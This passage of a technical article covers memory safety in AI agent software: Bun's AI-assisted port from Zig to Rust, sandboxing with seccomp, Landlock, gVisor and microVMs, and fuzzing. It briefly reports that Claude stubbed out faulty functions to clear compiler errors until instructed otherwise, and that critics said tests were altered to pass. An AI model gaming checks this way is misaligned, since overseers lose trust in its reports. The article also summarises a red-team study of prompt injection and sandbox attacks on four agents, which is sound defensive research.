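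Bun's team ran its tests with a sanitizer and fuzzed the runtime's functions around the clock. But both methods find a bug only if some test takes the faulty path. For the HTTP/2 bug, the test would need a listener that starts a request just when the table is full. The safety-checked builds on Windows don't detect a use-after-free.

Sumner also wanted to catch mistakes sooner. A fuzzer finds them after the team has merged the code, and a sanitizer finds them when the code runs, but a compiler error appears while the programmer is still writing. The team had considered stricter rules for its Zig code, with custom types that track when to free memory, but reviewers would have had to enforce those rules by hand. C++ would have automated much of the cleanup, but the team would still have depended on reviewers.

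### How Rust rules out a use-after-free

Every value in Rust has one owner, usually a variable, and the compiler adds code to free the value when its owner goes out of scope. A program can move a value to a new owner, but it can't use the old name afterwards. The C mistake of freeing a message and then logging it therefore doesn't compile:

```rust
let msg = String::from("aborted");
drop(msg);             // moves msg into drop, which frees it
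println!("{msg}");     // compiler error: msg has moved
```

A second `drop(msg)` would fail for the same reason, which rules out the double free.

Code that only needs a value for a while can borrow it through a reference. A reference can't outlive the value. At any moment a program can have several shared references to a value, which normally only allow reading, or one exclusive reference, which allows changes. A Rust version of the HTTP/2 code breaks that second rule:

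```rust
let stream = streams.get_mut(&id).unwrap();  // borrows from the table
call_listener(&mut streams);                 // compiler error
stream.closed = true;                        // the borrow lasts to here
```

The listener needs exclusive access to the table because it may add a stream, but `stream` is still borrowing from it. The programmer has to look the stream up again after the callback, which fixes the bug. Rust checks borrowing during compilation, so these checks don't slow the finished program. An index often isn't known until the program runs, so Rust checks indexes then and stops the program if one is out of range.

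The compiler can only enforce these rules where it can follow the references. A callback in Bun leaves Rust, runs inside the C++ engine JavaScriptCore, and may return to Rust through a raw pointer. The compiler cannot detect that this pointer leads to the same table, so Bun's programmers still have to prevent this kind of bug at the boundary between the two languages.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

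Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner ported them with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025. Anthropic therefore has an interest in how the port is described, but readers can check much of the account because Bun's code is public.

Sumner and Claude first wrote a guide for turning Zig patterns into Rust, and a table of how long each structure's memory had to last. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked in parallel. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the Rust, at least two others looked for bugs, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw only the change, without the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong.

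At one point, the translated code had about 16,000 compiler errors. Claude removed some of them by replacing the faulty functions with empty stubs, until Sumner changed the instructions.

The port took eleven days and about $165,000 of model use at Anthropic's public prices, or roughly 31 cents per line of Zig. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. The $165,000 excludes Sumner's own time and all repairs after the 14 May merge.

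The main evidence that the two versions behave alike is Bun's test suite. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they work with either version. On Debian Linux, the Rust version passed 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million checks. According to Bun's account of the port, the team skipped or deleted no tests. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics complained the developers had changed some tests to make the Rust version pass.

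Both statements could be true, and changing a test isn't always deceptive. One test required a deeply nested file to exhaust the stack and cause an error. The Rust version used less of the stack and read the file successfully, so it failed the test even though its behavior had improved. Still, a project without such a large test suite shouldn't expect the same result at the same price.

### A pipe that Rust freed too early

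Some of the mistakes that the reviewing copies caught had already got past the Rust compiler. One was in the code that starts other programs on Windows, where Bun uses pipes to exchange data with them. Bun relies on libuv, a C library, to close those pipes. The Rust code was roughly this:

```rust
StdioResult::Buffer(mut pipe) => {
    pipe.close(on_pipe_close);   // libuv keeps the pipe's address
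}                                // Rust frees the pipe here
```

libuv closes a pipe asynchronously. The call to `close` returns at once, but libuv goes on using the pipe's address until its next round of work, and then calls `on_pipe_close`, which frees the pipe. By that time Rust has already freed it, because its owner went out of scope at the closing brace. libuv therefore uses freed memory, and the callback then frees the same block again.

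Zig has no automatic cleanup, so nothing would have freed the pipe at the brace. The feature that prevents most such bugs in Rust caused this one. The correction was to give up Rust's ownership before the call, which leaves the callback as the only code that frees the pipe:

```rust
Box::leak(pipe).close(on_pipe_close);
```

The compiler accepted the first version because `close` only borrowed the pipe, and under Rust's rules the borrow ended when the function returned. If `close` had taken ownership of the pipe, the same mistake would have been impossible anywhere in Bun. The protection Rust gives a program that uses C code therefore depends on how accurately the programmers describe that code's behaviour to the compiler.

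### Thirteen thousand unsafe blocks

Around the time of the merge, a figure of 13,044 unsafe blocks began to circulate. besthub.dev's *Bun v1.3.14 Released* repeats it without naming a source or a method, and its origin remains unclear. Other counts show that it is about the right size:

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A comment quoted in the FreeBSD forum thread *AI and Rust triggers* | Lines that contain `unsafe {` | 10,428 |
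| Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026) | Unsafe blocks, on 21 May | 13,365 |
| Bun's account from July | The keyword `unsafe` | About 13,000 |

Critics compared the port with handwritten Rust programs. *Bun Undergoes Major Rust Rewrite Amid Stability Concerns and Anthropic Integration Questions* compared it with uv, a Python package manager. That comparison is unfair to Bun in one respect, because Bun uses unsafe blocks to call its C++ JavaScript engine, and uv has no such engine.

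Bun's team replied with the audit, which it labels as AI-generated. The audit compares Bun with other JavaScript runtimes by the number of unsafe blocks per thousand lines. That number depends mostly on how directly a program's code interacts with C and how its developers divide the code. Deno, a rival runtime, keeps its connection to Google's V8 engine in a separate package and writes much of the rest in TypeScript, so its main Rust code looks cleaner by this measure.

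But the audit also supports the critics. It estimates that the team could replace about 9,300 of the 13,365 blocks (70%) with safe code, because those blocks came from the hurried translation from Zig, a wish for speed or other avoidable reasons, and C++ didn't require them. Some of the most common kinds of block bypass the rule about exclusive references that would have rejected the HTTP/2 code.

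The audit found a more serious problem in some of Bun's safe functions. Safe code should never be able to corrupt memory by calling a safe function, but calling these could cause invalid memory accesses. The audit made fixing them the top priority, though doing so would not reduce the number of unsafe blocks.

In July the unsafe blocks covered about 27,000 of 780,000 lines, or 3.5%, and 78% of the blocks were a single line. This makes them easier to review, but one line can still cause harm, as with the pipe and with Ollama's use of `unsafe.Slice` in Go.

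Repairs continued after the merge. *GC fixes, resolver hardening, and CI guardrails* (2026), a summary of changes from early June, lists several fixes for use-after-free and lifetime problems. One fix restored information about how long data lasts in the code that prints style sheets. That information had been hidden from the compiler, which can now check it.

### What users got

Claude Code switched to the Rust version of Bun on 17 June, two months before the stable release. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, independently confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in an installed copy of Claude Code. According to Sumner, the program started 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise barely anyone noticed the change.

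The stable release took longer than Sumner had promised. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen) lists a series of missed dates, starting with 7 July. Bun (2026) announced version 1.4 on 20 August. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026), published on 10 October, reports 166 more fixes, though most of the changes it describes are unrelated to memory safety.

By July the team knew of 19 regressions from the port and had fixed all of them. Several came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Zig's `assert` always runs the expression inside it, while Rust's `debug_assert!` skips it in release builds. One such expression added a file to a list, so a feature for reloading web pages worked in testing but broke in the released program.

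Another regression shows the benefit of bounds checks. Bun keeps a list of file names, and the Zig code had an off-by-one error that only a program with about 8.4 million names could reach. The Rust port accidentally lowered the limit to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded it. The Rust version stopped with an error where the released Zig version would have written past the end of an array. But the team could have had the same protection without a rewrite by shipping Zig's safety-checked mode on macOS and Linux.

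The clearest measured improvement was in memory leaks. A program that bundled the same project 2,000 times used 6,745 MB of memory with the last Zig version and 609 MB with the new version. Bun also reports that the port fixed 128 other bugs, from crashes to wrongly coloured help text. It has not published the number of memory bugs per line before and after the port, which would be the most useful figure for judging its security.

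Prisma, a database company, tested the Rust version in its cloud service and found that it handled failures that had caused problems for the Zig version. Prisma still concluded that the unsafe code needed an audit and that people would have to rework the translated parts in small pieces.

### A C flaw in the Rust version

Bun's team has no plan to drop its C and C++ libraries, which include JavaScriptCore, the web server and the HTTP/3 code. In October 2026, one of these libraries, the decoder for Google's Brotli compression format, turned out to have an out-of-bounds write.

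Websites use Brotli to compress pages. A compressed stream can switch the decoder between types of data, and some of these switches are invalid. Akamai's *Inside Node2Shell* explains that the decoder treated an invalid switch as a sign that more input was coming. It therefore kept adding bytes to an eight-byte buffer and wrote past the end.

Hacktron's *Node2Shell* lists Bun versions from 1.0.21 up to 1.4.4 as affected, and 1.4.4 is apparently the first fixed release. The range includes both Zig and Rust versions because the port left the decoder unchanged. Executables with Bun built in, such as Claude Code, need a rebuild to get a new decoder.

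An agent is at risk because it may fetch a compressed page from a hostile server. According to Help Net Security's *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)* (2026), the security company Imperva demonstrated code execution through the same flaw in Node.js, though only after several attempts. Attackers were using a public exploit within days of the announcement.

Other projects had translated the decoder into Go, so the effects of the same bug can be compared across languages. IBTimes UK's *Google's Brotli Bug Could Let Hackers Hijack Apps, Crash Servers* reports that Go's checks prevent the overwrite but that a malformed stream can still crash the program. An attacker can therefore use the bug to interrupt a Go server but not to take it over. Rust programs that had wrapped the C decoder did not have this protection. OpenSourceMalware's *CVE-2026-111497 Brotli Bug Reaches Far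 Beyond Node.js* (2026) lists native extensions for Rust among the many places where developers had copied the C code.

### Evidence from Android

Android contains much more Rust than Bun does, and also a large amount of C and C++, so Google can compare their vulnerability rates. In November 2025, its Android team reported one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, and said it had fixed the flaw before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++.

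The difference is too large to dismiss, but the exact ratio is unreliable because one side of it is based on a single bug. Much of the C and C++ code is also older, so researchers have had longer to search it. The share of Android vulnerabilities that are memory bugs is a steadier measure, and it fell from 76% in 2019 to below 20% in 2025.

Android's one Rust bug was a buffer overflow in the unsafe code of an image decoder. Google estimates that roughly 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks, which is close to Bun's share. So a project can have few memory-safety bugs even if a few percent of its Rust code is unsafe. However, most of Android's Rust was written in Rust from the start, while Bun's unsafe blocks often keep habits from Zig, so it is too early to expect Bun to match Android's bug rate.

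Google achieved this mostly by using safe languages for new code and leaving old code in place. Programmers find and fix bugs in old code over time, so the newest code tends to have the most bugs. Guidance from CISA and the NSA in June 2025 also favours gradual adoption over rewriting everything, starting with new code and the most exposed components. In an agent, these would be the parts that read data from untrusted sources, such as media decoders and model loaders. Bun's port shows that AI has made full rewrites much cheaper, so cost is now a weaker argument against them, but a rewrite still replaces well-tested code with new code.

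### Flaws that Rust doesn't prevent

Rust does not check whether a program should trust a request. In 360 Vulnerability Research Institute's study, attackers could guess the Rust assistant's pairing code because the assistant trusted a header that they wrote themselves, and every memory access in the attack was valid.

Phoronix's *Rustls 0.23.46 Released With Four Security Fixes* describes four security flaws in Rustls, a Rust library for encrypted connections. None of them was memory corruption. One flaw could cause a connection's secret keys to be written to a log file, exposing the same kind of secret as Heartbleed did. Another, in a feature that is off by default, let a stranger make the program reserve up to 1 GB of memory before proving who they were.

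A panic can also be a security problem. When Rust or Go stops a program to prevent an out-of-bounds write, the users of a shared server lose their sessions. For an agent that holds passwords, a crash is usually better than an out-of-bounds write, but the lost sessions are a reason to restart the failed part separately from the rest.

### Cheaper protection for existing C and C++

Much of the code under an agent will stay in C and C++ for years. Its developers can add some protection without rewriting it:

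| Option | What it needs | What it stops | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened C++ standard library | A new build with a different setting | Bad indexes into C++'s own lists and strings | About 0.3% in speed, on average, in Google's services |
| Memory tagging | A processor that supports it | Most accesses that stray into another block or a freed one | About 3% of memory for the tags, and a loss of speed that varies by chip |
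| Fil-C | A new build of the program and all its libraries | Accesses outside a block or after its release | Often between 1.5 and 4 times slower |

The hardened library is the obvious first step because it adds so little overhead. Google saw crashes from invalid accesses fall by about 30% after turning it on. The library would have caught the llama.cpp bug that read the last item of an empty list, and stopped the server in a controlled way. It doesn't protect raw pointers or C code, so it wouldn't have helped with FFmpeg's video decoder.

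Memory tagging gives every 16 bytes of memory a 4-bit tag and stores a matching tag in the pointer. The processor reports an error if the two differ. With 16 possible tags, a stray access has about a 1 in 16 chance of matching by luck. Tagging would probably have caught the stray write that an invalid tensor index caused in vLLM. But mainly recent Arm chips support it, and many inference servers have Intel or AMD processors.

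Fil-C is a compiler that keeps a hidden record of which block of memory each pointer may access. Its slowdown would be a serious problem in an inference engine but hardly noticeable in some other code, such as an image decoder. If an image takes 20 milliseconds to decode, a fourfold slowdown adds 60 milliseconds to an answer that may take the model several seconds. Bun couldn't use Fil-C for everything because its JavaScript engine, JavaScriptCore, generates machine code as it runs, which Fil-C doesn't support.

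None of the three would have stopped the first out-of-bounds bytes in Brotli. The eight-byte buffer is part of a larger structure that holds the decoder's state, and the overflow starts by overwriting the rest of that structure. Tagging and Fil-C both treat the structure as one block, so they would detect the overflow only when it passed the end of the structure.

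## How can unsafe code be isolated when it cannot be replaced?

A developer who has to keep a C decoder can assume that an attacker will eventually take control of it, and decide in advance what the decoder can access. The attacker could also bypass any checks inside the decoder's process, so something outside that process has to enforce the limits.

Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* limits code in Google's browser to two of three properties: handling untrustworthy input, using a memory-unsafe language, and running with high privilege. A C decoder for images from the web already has the first two, so it has to run with low privilege. Chrome's security team generally rejects new code that has all three.

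An agent that decodes such a picture in the process that holds its user's passwords breaks the rule. Its developer can't control what strangers put on the web, and there may be no good decoder for the format in a safe language, but the developer can still change the privilege the decoder runs with.

### From a separate process to a virtual machine

The simplest boundary is a separate process. A stray read in the decoder then can't reach the agent's keys, and a crash ends only the decoder. But the two programs have to exchange data, which slows the program and adds code that may have bugs of its own, according to *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (Bars, Schloegel and colleagues, 2025). A separate process also normally runs as the same user, so an attacker who controls it can still open that user's files and send them anywhere.

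Linux has two features that remove these rights, and a program can use both without administrator access. The first, seccomp, gives a process a list of permitted system calls, and the kernel refuses all others. A decoder that only reads a file, allocates memory and writes out pixels needs very few system calls. But seccomp cannot reliably filter by file name, because a system call contains only the address of the name, and another thread could change the text at that address after a check. The second, Landlock, can restrict file access through kernel rules about which folders a process may read or write. It can also restrict which network ports the process may use.

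Wang and Zheng (2026) combine the two in Sandlock, a tool that confines the commands agents run. On their workstation, it added about 5 ms to the start of a small program. The database Redis handled 75,200 write requests per second inside Sandlock and 75,500 outside, a difference that could be noise. In Docker, the most common container software, Redis reached about 76% of its normal speed. Wang and Zheng tested their own tool on one machine, but the result is plausible because the kernel handles most system calls by itself. Calls that must be checked by Sandlock's supervisor program take longer. A short network exchange took 55 microseconds instead of 20, which wouldn't matter to an agent that waits seconds for a model's response.

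A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, but all containers on a machine share one kernel. A kernel bug that an attacker can reach from one container therefore threatens all of them (*Tracekit Box*, 2026). *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products for running AI-written code. Daytona, the one that used ordinary containers, exposed the host's exact kernel version to programs and had no seccomp filter on the processes examined.

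gVisor puts a second kernel, a Go program, between the container and Linux. It answers most system calls itself, and in the same comparison its filter let it make only 84 different calls to the host. The extra step costs time. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in healthcare, reports 2 to 5 ms more for each new network connection and 20 to 40% more for reading files in sequence. The models in that deployment took 500 to 3,000 ms to respond, so users would hardly notice. A tool that reads thousands of source files might suffer more.

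A micro-virtual machine, or microVM, runs a complete guest kernel on the processor's virtualization hardware, with only a few simulated devices. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel still needs a flaw in the program that runs the virtual machine, in the host kernel or in the hardware to escape. Firecracker, one such program, was limited to 55 host system calls in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's test. MicroVMs need hardware virtualization on the host, which may not be available on a rented server that is itself a virtual machine.

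WebAssembly can isolate code without a new process. Developers can compile C libraries to this instruction format, which confines the compiled code's memory accesses to one region. Firefox uses the RLBox framework to run some of its font, XML and audio libraries this way. The library's bugs remain. If FFmpeg's JPEG2000 decoder ran as WebAssembly, a malicious video could still cause an overflow that overwrites the decoder's own data and produces false pictures, but the overflow couldn't reach a password elsewhere in the process. The developer has to rebuild the library, and the confined code usually runs somewhat slower.

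| Boundary | What an attacker inside it can attack next | Approximate start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Process with seccomp and Landlock | The host kernel, through the permitted calls | 6 ms |
| Docker container | The host kernel, through many more calls | 300 ms |
| gVisor | gVisor's own kernel, then a small part of the host's | 200 ms |
| Firecracker microVM | The guest kernel, then Firecracker and a small part of the host's | 100 ms |
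| WebAssembly module | The functions that the surrounding program offers it | No new process to start |

The startup times come from Wang and Zheng, who describe testing only Sandlock and Docker, so the figures for gVisor and Firecracker are rough. *Tracekit Box* reports that Firecracker starts in the low hundreds of milliseconds.

### Loading the software takes longer than starting the sandbox

A sandbox for data analysis needs software packages, which can slow its startup. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed a container that needed three large Python packages and had none of its files on the machine. It took 17.4 seconds to be ready, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the packages. With the packages already on disk, importing any one of them took between 1 and 7.3 seconds, depending on whether Python had already compiled it.

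Their solution is to restore a snapshot, a saved copy of a process's memory with the packages already loaded. The restore time grew with the snapshot's size:

```
restore time  =  0.32 s  +  0.0031 s per MB

for 100 MB:      0.32    +  0.31    =   0.63 s
```

It is hard to choose which packages to include in a snapshot for a general coding agent. In 30.8% of the 6,833 sessions studied, the agent imported a new package after its first step. A video decoder, by contrast, needs the same few libraries every time, so one small snapshot would be enough.

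However, all copies of a snapshot have the same memory layout unless something rearranges it, so each failed guess at an address improves an attacker's odds on the next. Server workers copied from one parent process have the same weakness. For a program that loads in a few milliseconds, a snapshot isn't worth the added risk.

### Sixteen attacks on four agents

Pirch and colleagues ask which boundaries of this kind agents already have. They extend the comparison between an agent's runtime and a kernel, matching skills to programs, the model's context to a process's memory, the agent's files to a disk, and its scheduled tasks to the kernel's scheduler. An operating system enforces the separation between such parts in a lower layer that programs can't interfere with, but many agents run them all at the same level of trust.

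The researchers assume an attacker who knows the agent's source code and default settings. The attacker can send the agent messages or plant material in a skill, file or website, but has no direct access to the machine. The researchers also assume that the model will do whatever the attacker wants, much as this section assumes that the decoder will.

They chose the most popular agent on GitHub from each of four groups and tried 16 attacks, counting an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. Five of the 16 tested the sandbox by going after the agent's code, configuration, system prompt, environment variables and stored credentials:

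| Agent | Design | Successful attacks, of 16 | Successful sandbox attacks, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features, no sandbox by default | 16 | 5 |
| IronClaw | Rust core, with tools in WebAssembly | 7 | 1 |
| Nanobot | Small Python core, with its optional sandbox on | 7 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a sandbox | 11 | 1 |

None of these attacks used a memory bug, but the results are still relevant to memory bugs because they show what someone who controls one part of an agent can reach from there. Sandboxing made a large difference to the five attacks it was meant to stop but did much less against the others. On all four agents, one user could obtain another user's data, and an attacker could make the agent message people the attacker chose.

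The totals are a poor basis for ranking. Four of the attacks didn't apply to IronClaw, mostly because it lacked the relevant feature, and it resisted 5 of the remaining 12. The table also gives a leaked system prompt and a stolen password equal weight.

The results also depended on the model. The main tests used an open-weight Qwen model. When the researchers repeated them with GPT-5.5, only 5 of the 16 attacks on OpenClaw worked, although they didn't tailor their prompts much to the new model. The number that worked on IronClaw fell only from 7 to 6. A more careful model gives some protection against attacks that work through the model, but not against a buffer overflow in an image library.

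### One sandbox per tool, or one around the whole agent

NEAR AI's IronClaw runs each untrusted tool in its own WebAssembly sandbox. A tool can't use the network, secrets or other tools unless someone grants it permission, and its web requests can go only to approved addresses. According to the notes in IronClaw's source code, each call runs a fresh copy of the tool with limited memory and processor time, so damage from one call doesn't carry over to the next.

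A tool in IronClaw can use a password without having access to it. The tool prepares a request, and the runtime checks the address, scans the request for secrets that shouldn't be there, adds the password and sends the request. The runtime also scans the reply before passing it to the tool. An attacker who takes control of the tool through a memory bug can misuse its permissions but can't read the password from its memory.

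This arrangement protects the runtime from its tools, but not from native libraries that IronClaw's core calls itself. A bug in one of those libraries would be outside the sandbox, where the passwords are kept. Pirch and colleagues also note that the WebAssembly sandbox covers only tools that IronClaw calls directly, not those it reaches through a Model Context Protocol server.

NemoClaw runs all of OpenClaw inside a container. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* describes Landlock rules for files, seccomp filters, and a gateway outside the container that blocks every outbound connection the policy doesn't list. These controls limit the damage from a memory bug anywhere in OpenClaw, including Node.js and every native add-on, without rewriting OpenClaw or recompiling a library. But they don't isolate users or skills inside the container from each other. Every attack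 from one user or skill on another succeeded against NemoClaw, and a memory bug in its image decoder could expose every conversation in the same process.

Some of NemoClaw's network rules specify which program may use a connection. For example, one rule allows only Git to contact GitHub. The gateway identifies the program by a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of its file on disk, and detects if somebody replaces that file. This is useful against a malicious script that tries to contact GitHub directly, but it would probably not stop an attacker who exploits a memory bug in Git, because the attacker's code would run inside the approved program without changing the file on disk.

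The owner can also loosen the rules. NVIDIA warns that each permitted address is a possible route for stolen data. An optional "Personal" setting lets any program in the sandbox contact nearly any address on the two usual web ports. NVIDIA recommends it only for trusted prompts and data, which rules out agents that read strangers' web pages.

The two designs work well together. A sandbox around the agent limits the harm from bugs nobody thought to isolate, and a smaller sandbox around each risky tool keeps bugs in that tool from affecting the rest of the agent.

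### A design for an agent that summarizes videos

Suppose a company wants an agent that takes the address of a web video and returns a written summary. It has to support many formats, so it needs FFmpeg. The company could divide the work like this:

```
web  ->  fetcher  ->  decoder  ->  agent  ->  broker  ->  model service

access:  public web   one file     broker     model key
```

The fetcher is a small program written in Go or Rust. It downloads the video up to a size limit and blocks requests to addresses inside the company's network. It holds no keys and doesn't parse the video.

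For each video, the agent's runtime starts a new decoder process and gives it the open file. Before reading any of the video, the decoder applies seccomp and Landlock rules to itself that prevent it from opening other files, using the network or starting programs. The runtime also passes it no environment variables, since these often contain keys, and stops it if it exceeds a time or memory limit.

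The decoder sends back plain pixels, because the format of its reply matters as much as its permissions. If it returned a PNG file, the agent would need a PNG decoder, and a compromised FFmpeg could attack that. Chromium recommends turning a complex file into a much simpler form inside the sandbox, with a bitmap as its example. Here the runtime can fix the size and number of the pictures in advance, so the decoder doesn't supply any lengths at all:

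```python
FRAME = 640 * 360 * 3          # 691,200 bytes: red, green and blue

frames = [read_exactly(pipe, FRAME) for _ in range(60)]
if pipe.read(1):               # anything after the last frame
    raise BadVideo
```

`read_exactly` reads the given number of bytes and raises an error if the decoder sends fewer. Sixty pictures, one for every ten seconds of a ten-minute video, come to about 41 MB. The decoder scales every picture to the same size, and the runtime can also treat the sound as a fixed number of samples.

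Shared memory would avoid copying those 41 MB, but the decoder could change the data after the runtime had checked it. For this reason, Chromium tells its developers to copy certain messages out of shared memory before parsing them. Fixed-size pictures leave little to change, but a pipe is simpler, and copying takes a tiny fraction of the time the model needs.

Like the router in OpenShell, a separate credential broker adds the model service's key to the agent's requests. The broker accepts only one kind of request to one address and enforces a daily spending limit. NVIDIA handles web-search keys similarly. The agent's settings contain a placeholder, which the gateway replaces with the real key only when a request matches the policy.

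A firewall outside all these processes lets the fetcher contact the public web, the agent contact only the fetcher and the broker, and the broker contact only the model service.

Android has used a similar design for years. According to Android's *Media framework hardening*, version 7.0 split one large media program into several processes, each with only the permissions it needed. The Android Developers Blog (2019) reports that about 80% of the serious media vulnerabilities in 2018 were in software codecs, the code that compresses and decompresses sound and video. Android 10 therefore moved the codecs into a separate, tighter sandbox.

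The extra processes add overhead. Android Authority calls Android's arrangement safer but inefficient, and Chromium's developers have found that a new process sometimes adds too much overhead for a feature they want to ship. A browser may decode dozens of small images for a single page, whereas the video agent starts one decoder for a job that takes many seconds. Even a microVM would therefore add little to the wait.

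### What a compromised decoder could still do

Suppose an attacker submits a video like the one that could take over vLLM's server. FFmpeg writes past its buffer and the attacker's code starts running. But the process holds no keys and has no network access, and the only file the code can access is the attacker's own video. If the decoder crashes, the user gets an error for that video and a new decoder handles the next one.

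The attacker can still send false pictures. The summary might then describe something a viewer of the video would never see, which would matter if the company used the agent to check videos for banned content. The pictures could also contain text instructing the model. This gains the attacker little, since anybody can put text in an ordinary video, but the agent needs protection against prompt injection however good the decoder's sandbox is. If the agent's only tool is a request for a summary, an injected instruction can spoil the summary and do little else. If the agent can also send email, the sandbox around FFmpeg won't stop it from sending the wrong email. Wang and Zheng make the same point about programs connected with pipes, where their sandbox limits what each program can do but not what it writes into the pipe.

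The one-video rule also protects privacy. If the company kept a decoder running between videos to save time, code planted by a malicious video could stay in it and alter the next customer's private recording. The code could also hide parts of that recording in the pictures decoded from a later video submitted by the attacker, who could then try to recover them from the summary.

The attacker can waste processor time up to the limit, so the company should restrict how many videos one customer may submit at once. The attacker can also look for a bug in the code on the other side of the boundary. Bars and colleagues tested this in V8, Chrome's script engine, which keeps most script data in a sandboxed part of its memory. They assumed an attacker already controlled that memory, altered values in it as V8's trusted code read them, and found 19 security bugs. In some cases, the trusted code used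 a value from the sandbox without a proper check and overflowed a buffer outside it. In others, it read the same value twice, and an attacker could change it between the reads.

V8 exchanges many kinds of data with its sandbox. The video agent's runtime accepts only one kind, of a fixed size, and handles it in a language that checks memory access, so its developers have far fewer opportunities to make mistakes.

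### Memory bugs in the sandbox

Finally, the attacker can try to break out through the kernel. Linux is mostly C, so the company may seem to have just exchanged one large C program for another. Attackers and researchers have escaped from containers, virtual machines and browser sandboxes.

If a decoder is allowed only a few system calls, an attacker needs two bugs instead of one, and has much less choice about the second because it must be in kernel code that those calls can reach. For example, a process that can't open a network connection normally can't trigger a flaw in the kernel's network code.

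Extra layers of isolation help most if they fail for different reasons. Two nested containers share the host kernel, so a single kernel bug may defeat both. A WebAssembly module inside a process with a seccomp filter is a better combination, because a bug in the WebAssembly compiler doesn't weaken the kernel's filter.

It also helps to keep the trusted base small, meaning the code that has to be correct for the boundary to hold. FFmpeg is outside it because the design assumes that FFmpeg will fail. Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI), a system for running untrusted machine code, also leaves out the compiler. A separate verifier inspects the compiled code and rejects it unless every memory access stays within a 4 GB region, so it should catch the compiler's mistakes. *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System (2025)* applies mathematical proof to that verifier. Doing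 the same for all of FFmpeg or Linux would be impractical today. The proof doesn't cover LFI's runtime, which handles the program's requests and also has to be correct.

How well a product protects its host depends on more than the type of sandbox it uses. Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked whether programs could reach 14 kernel features that past attacks had exploited. Programs could reach 5 in gVisor, 7 in E2B (which uses Firecracker microVMs), 11 in Daytona's containers and 12 in Arrakis (which also uses microVMs). The count makes microVMs look less safe than they are, because a program that reaches a feature may reach only the guest's own kernel. Still, Arrakis gave programs access to the host's virtualization interface, which most programs don't need.

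How strong the isolation needs to be depends on who shares the machine. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel bugs from Sandlock's threat model and recommend microVMs for servers shared by customers who may attack each other. For one person's agent on a laptop, running each decoder in a filtered process is much safer than no isolation, and the process starts quickly enough that users have little reason to turn the protection off.

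Sandboxes also need updates. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that developers of the underlying sandbox software usually had a fix ready on the day they disclosed a flaw, but products built on that software could take much longer to adopt a new version. By May 2026, E2B had not changed the default Firecracker version for self-hosted installations in 399 days.

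## How are memory bugs found, verified and patched in agent software?

Developers have long looked for memory bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for failures. In 2026, AI models also began to find such bugs in large numbers, including some in code that fuzzers had tested for years. Finding a bug now often takes less work than confirming it, fixing it and getting the fix to everyone who has a copy of the faulty library.

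### Fuzzers and AddressSanitizer

A coverage-guided fuzzer starts from a few valid inputs (seeds) and changes them at random. The compiler adds counters to the program that record which branches each input takes. If a changed input reaches a new branch, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further, so it can get past a series of checks one at a time. Good seeds save a lot of work. Four random bytes have about a 1 in 4 billion chance of spelling GGUF, but a fuzzer that starts from a small valid model file already has those bytes.

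On its own, a fuzzer detects only crashes and hangs, and many invalid memory accesses cause neither. AddressSanitizer turns them into crashes. It puts a forbidden gap around each block of memory, keeps released blocks out of use for a while, and checks every read and write against a record of which bytes are valid. If the program then writes one byte past a buffer, it stops and AddressSanitizer reports the line of code. The checks roughly halve a program's speed, so developers mostly use them in testing.

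AddressSanitizer can report an error only if some input triggers it. It also misses a stray write that skips the guard gap between blocks and lands in another valid block, and an overflow that stays inside one structure, as the first overflowing bytes did in the Brotli flaw. Other sanitizers check for uninitialized memory and faulty arithmetic, but the usual arithmetic checks don't report unsigned integers that wrap around, because C allows it.

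llama.cpp's `ggml_nbytes` overflow shows how much depends on the harness, the small program that passes the fuzzer's input to the code under test. Suppose a seed file contains a one-dimensional tensor of n four-byte numbers, and the fuzzer flips one high bit in its length:

```
original length    n           size  4n
changed length     n + 2^62    size  4n + 2^64, which wraps to 4n
```

The calculated size is the same as before, so a check on it passes. If the harness then fills the tensor, AddressSanitizer should stop the program at the first write past the end of the buffer. The fuzzer misses the bug if the harness only reads the header, because nothing fails.

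Even good fuzzers miss many flaws. *REVELIO* (Hou, Wang et al., 2026) cites a comparison of 13 fuzzers in which the best detected only a third of the known flaws in a test collection.

### Test calls from a tool's schema

A tool's schema lists its arguments, so a program can generate test calls from it. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) did this for 3,405 tools on 273 Model Context Protocol servers. A language model reads each tool's description to work out what each argument means, because a file path and a web address may both be listed as plain strings. Prepared checks for that kind of argument then set which hostile values to try and what counts as a failure. The paper reports confirmed bugs in 343 tools, about 10%.

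Many of these bugs don't cause a crash. A tool that should stay in one folder may read a password file elsewhere and return normally, so a fuzzer that waits for crashes won't notice. For a handler in native code, a team needs both kinds of check, and should vary the sizes that the schema doesn't limit. A few lines are enough to find the overflow in the earlier example, where the schema allowed 200 characters and the buffer held 256 bytes:

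```python
for char in ("a", "é", "中", "😀"):              # 1, 2, 3 and 4 bytes each
    for count in (0, 1, 199, 200, 201, 10_000):
        call_handler("open_file", path=char * count)
```

With AddressSanitizer enabled, the handler fails at 199 characters for every input except the plain letter. The last two counts deliberately violate the schema because a forged call may bypass the validator.

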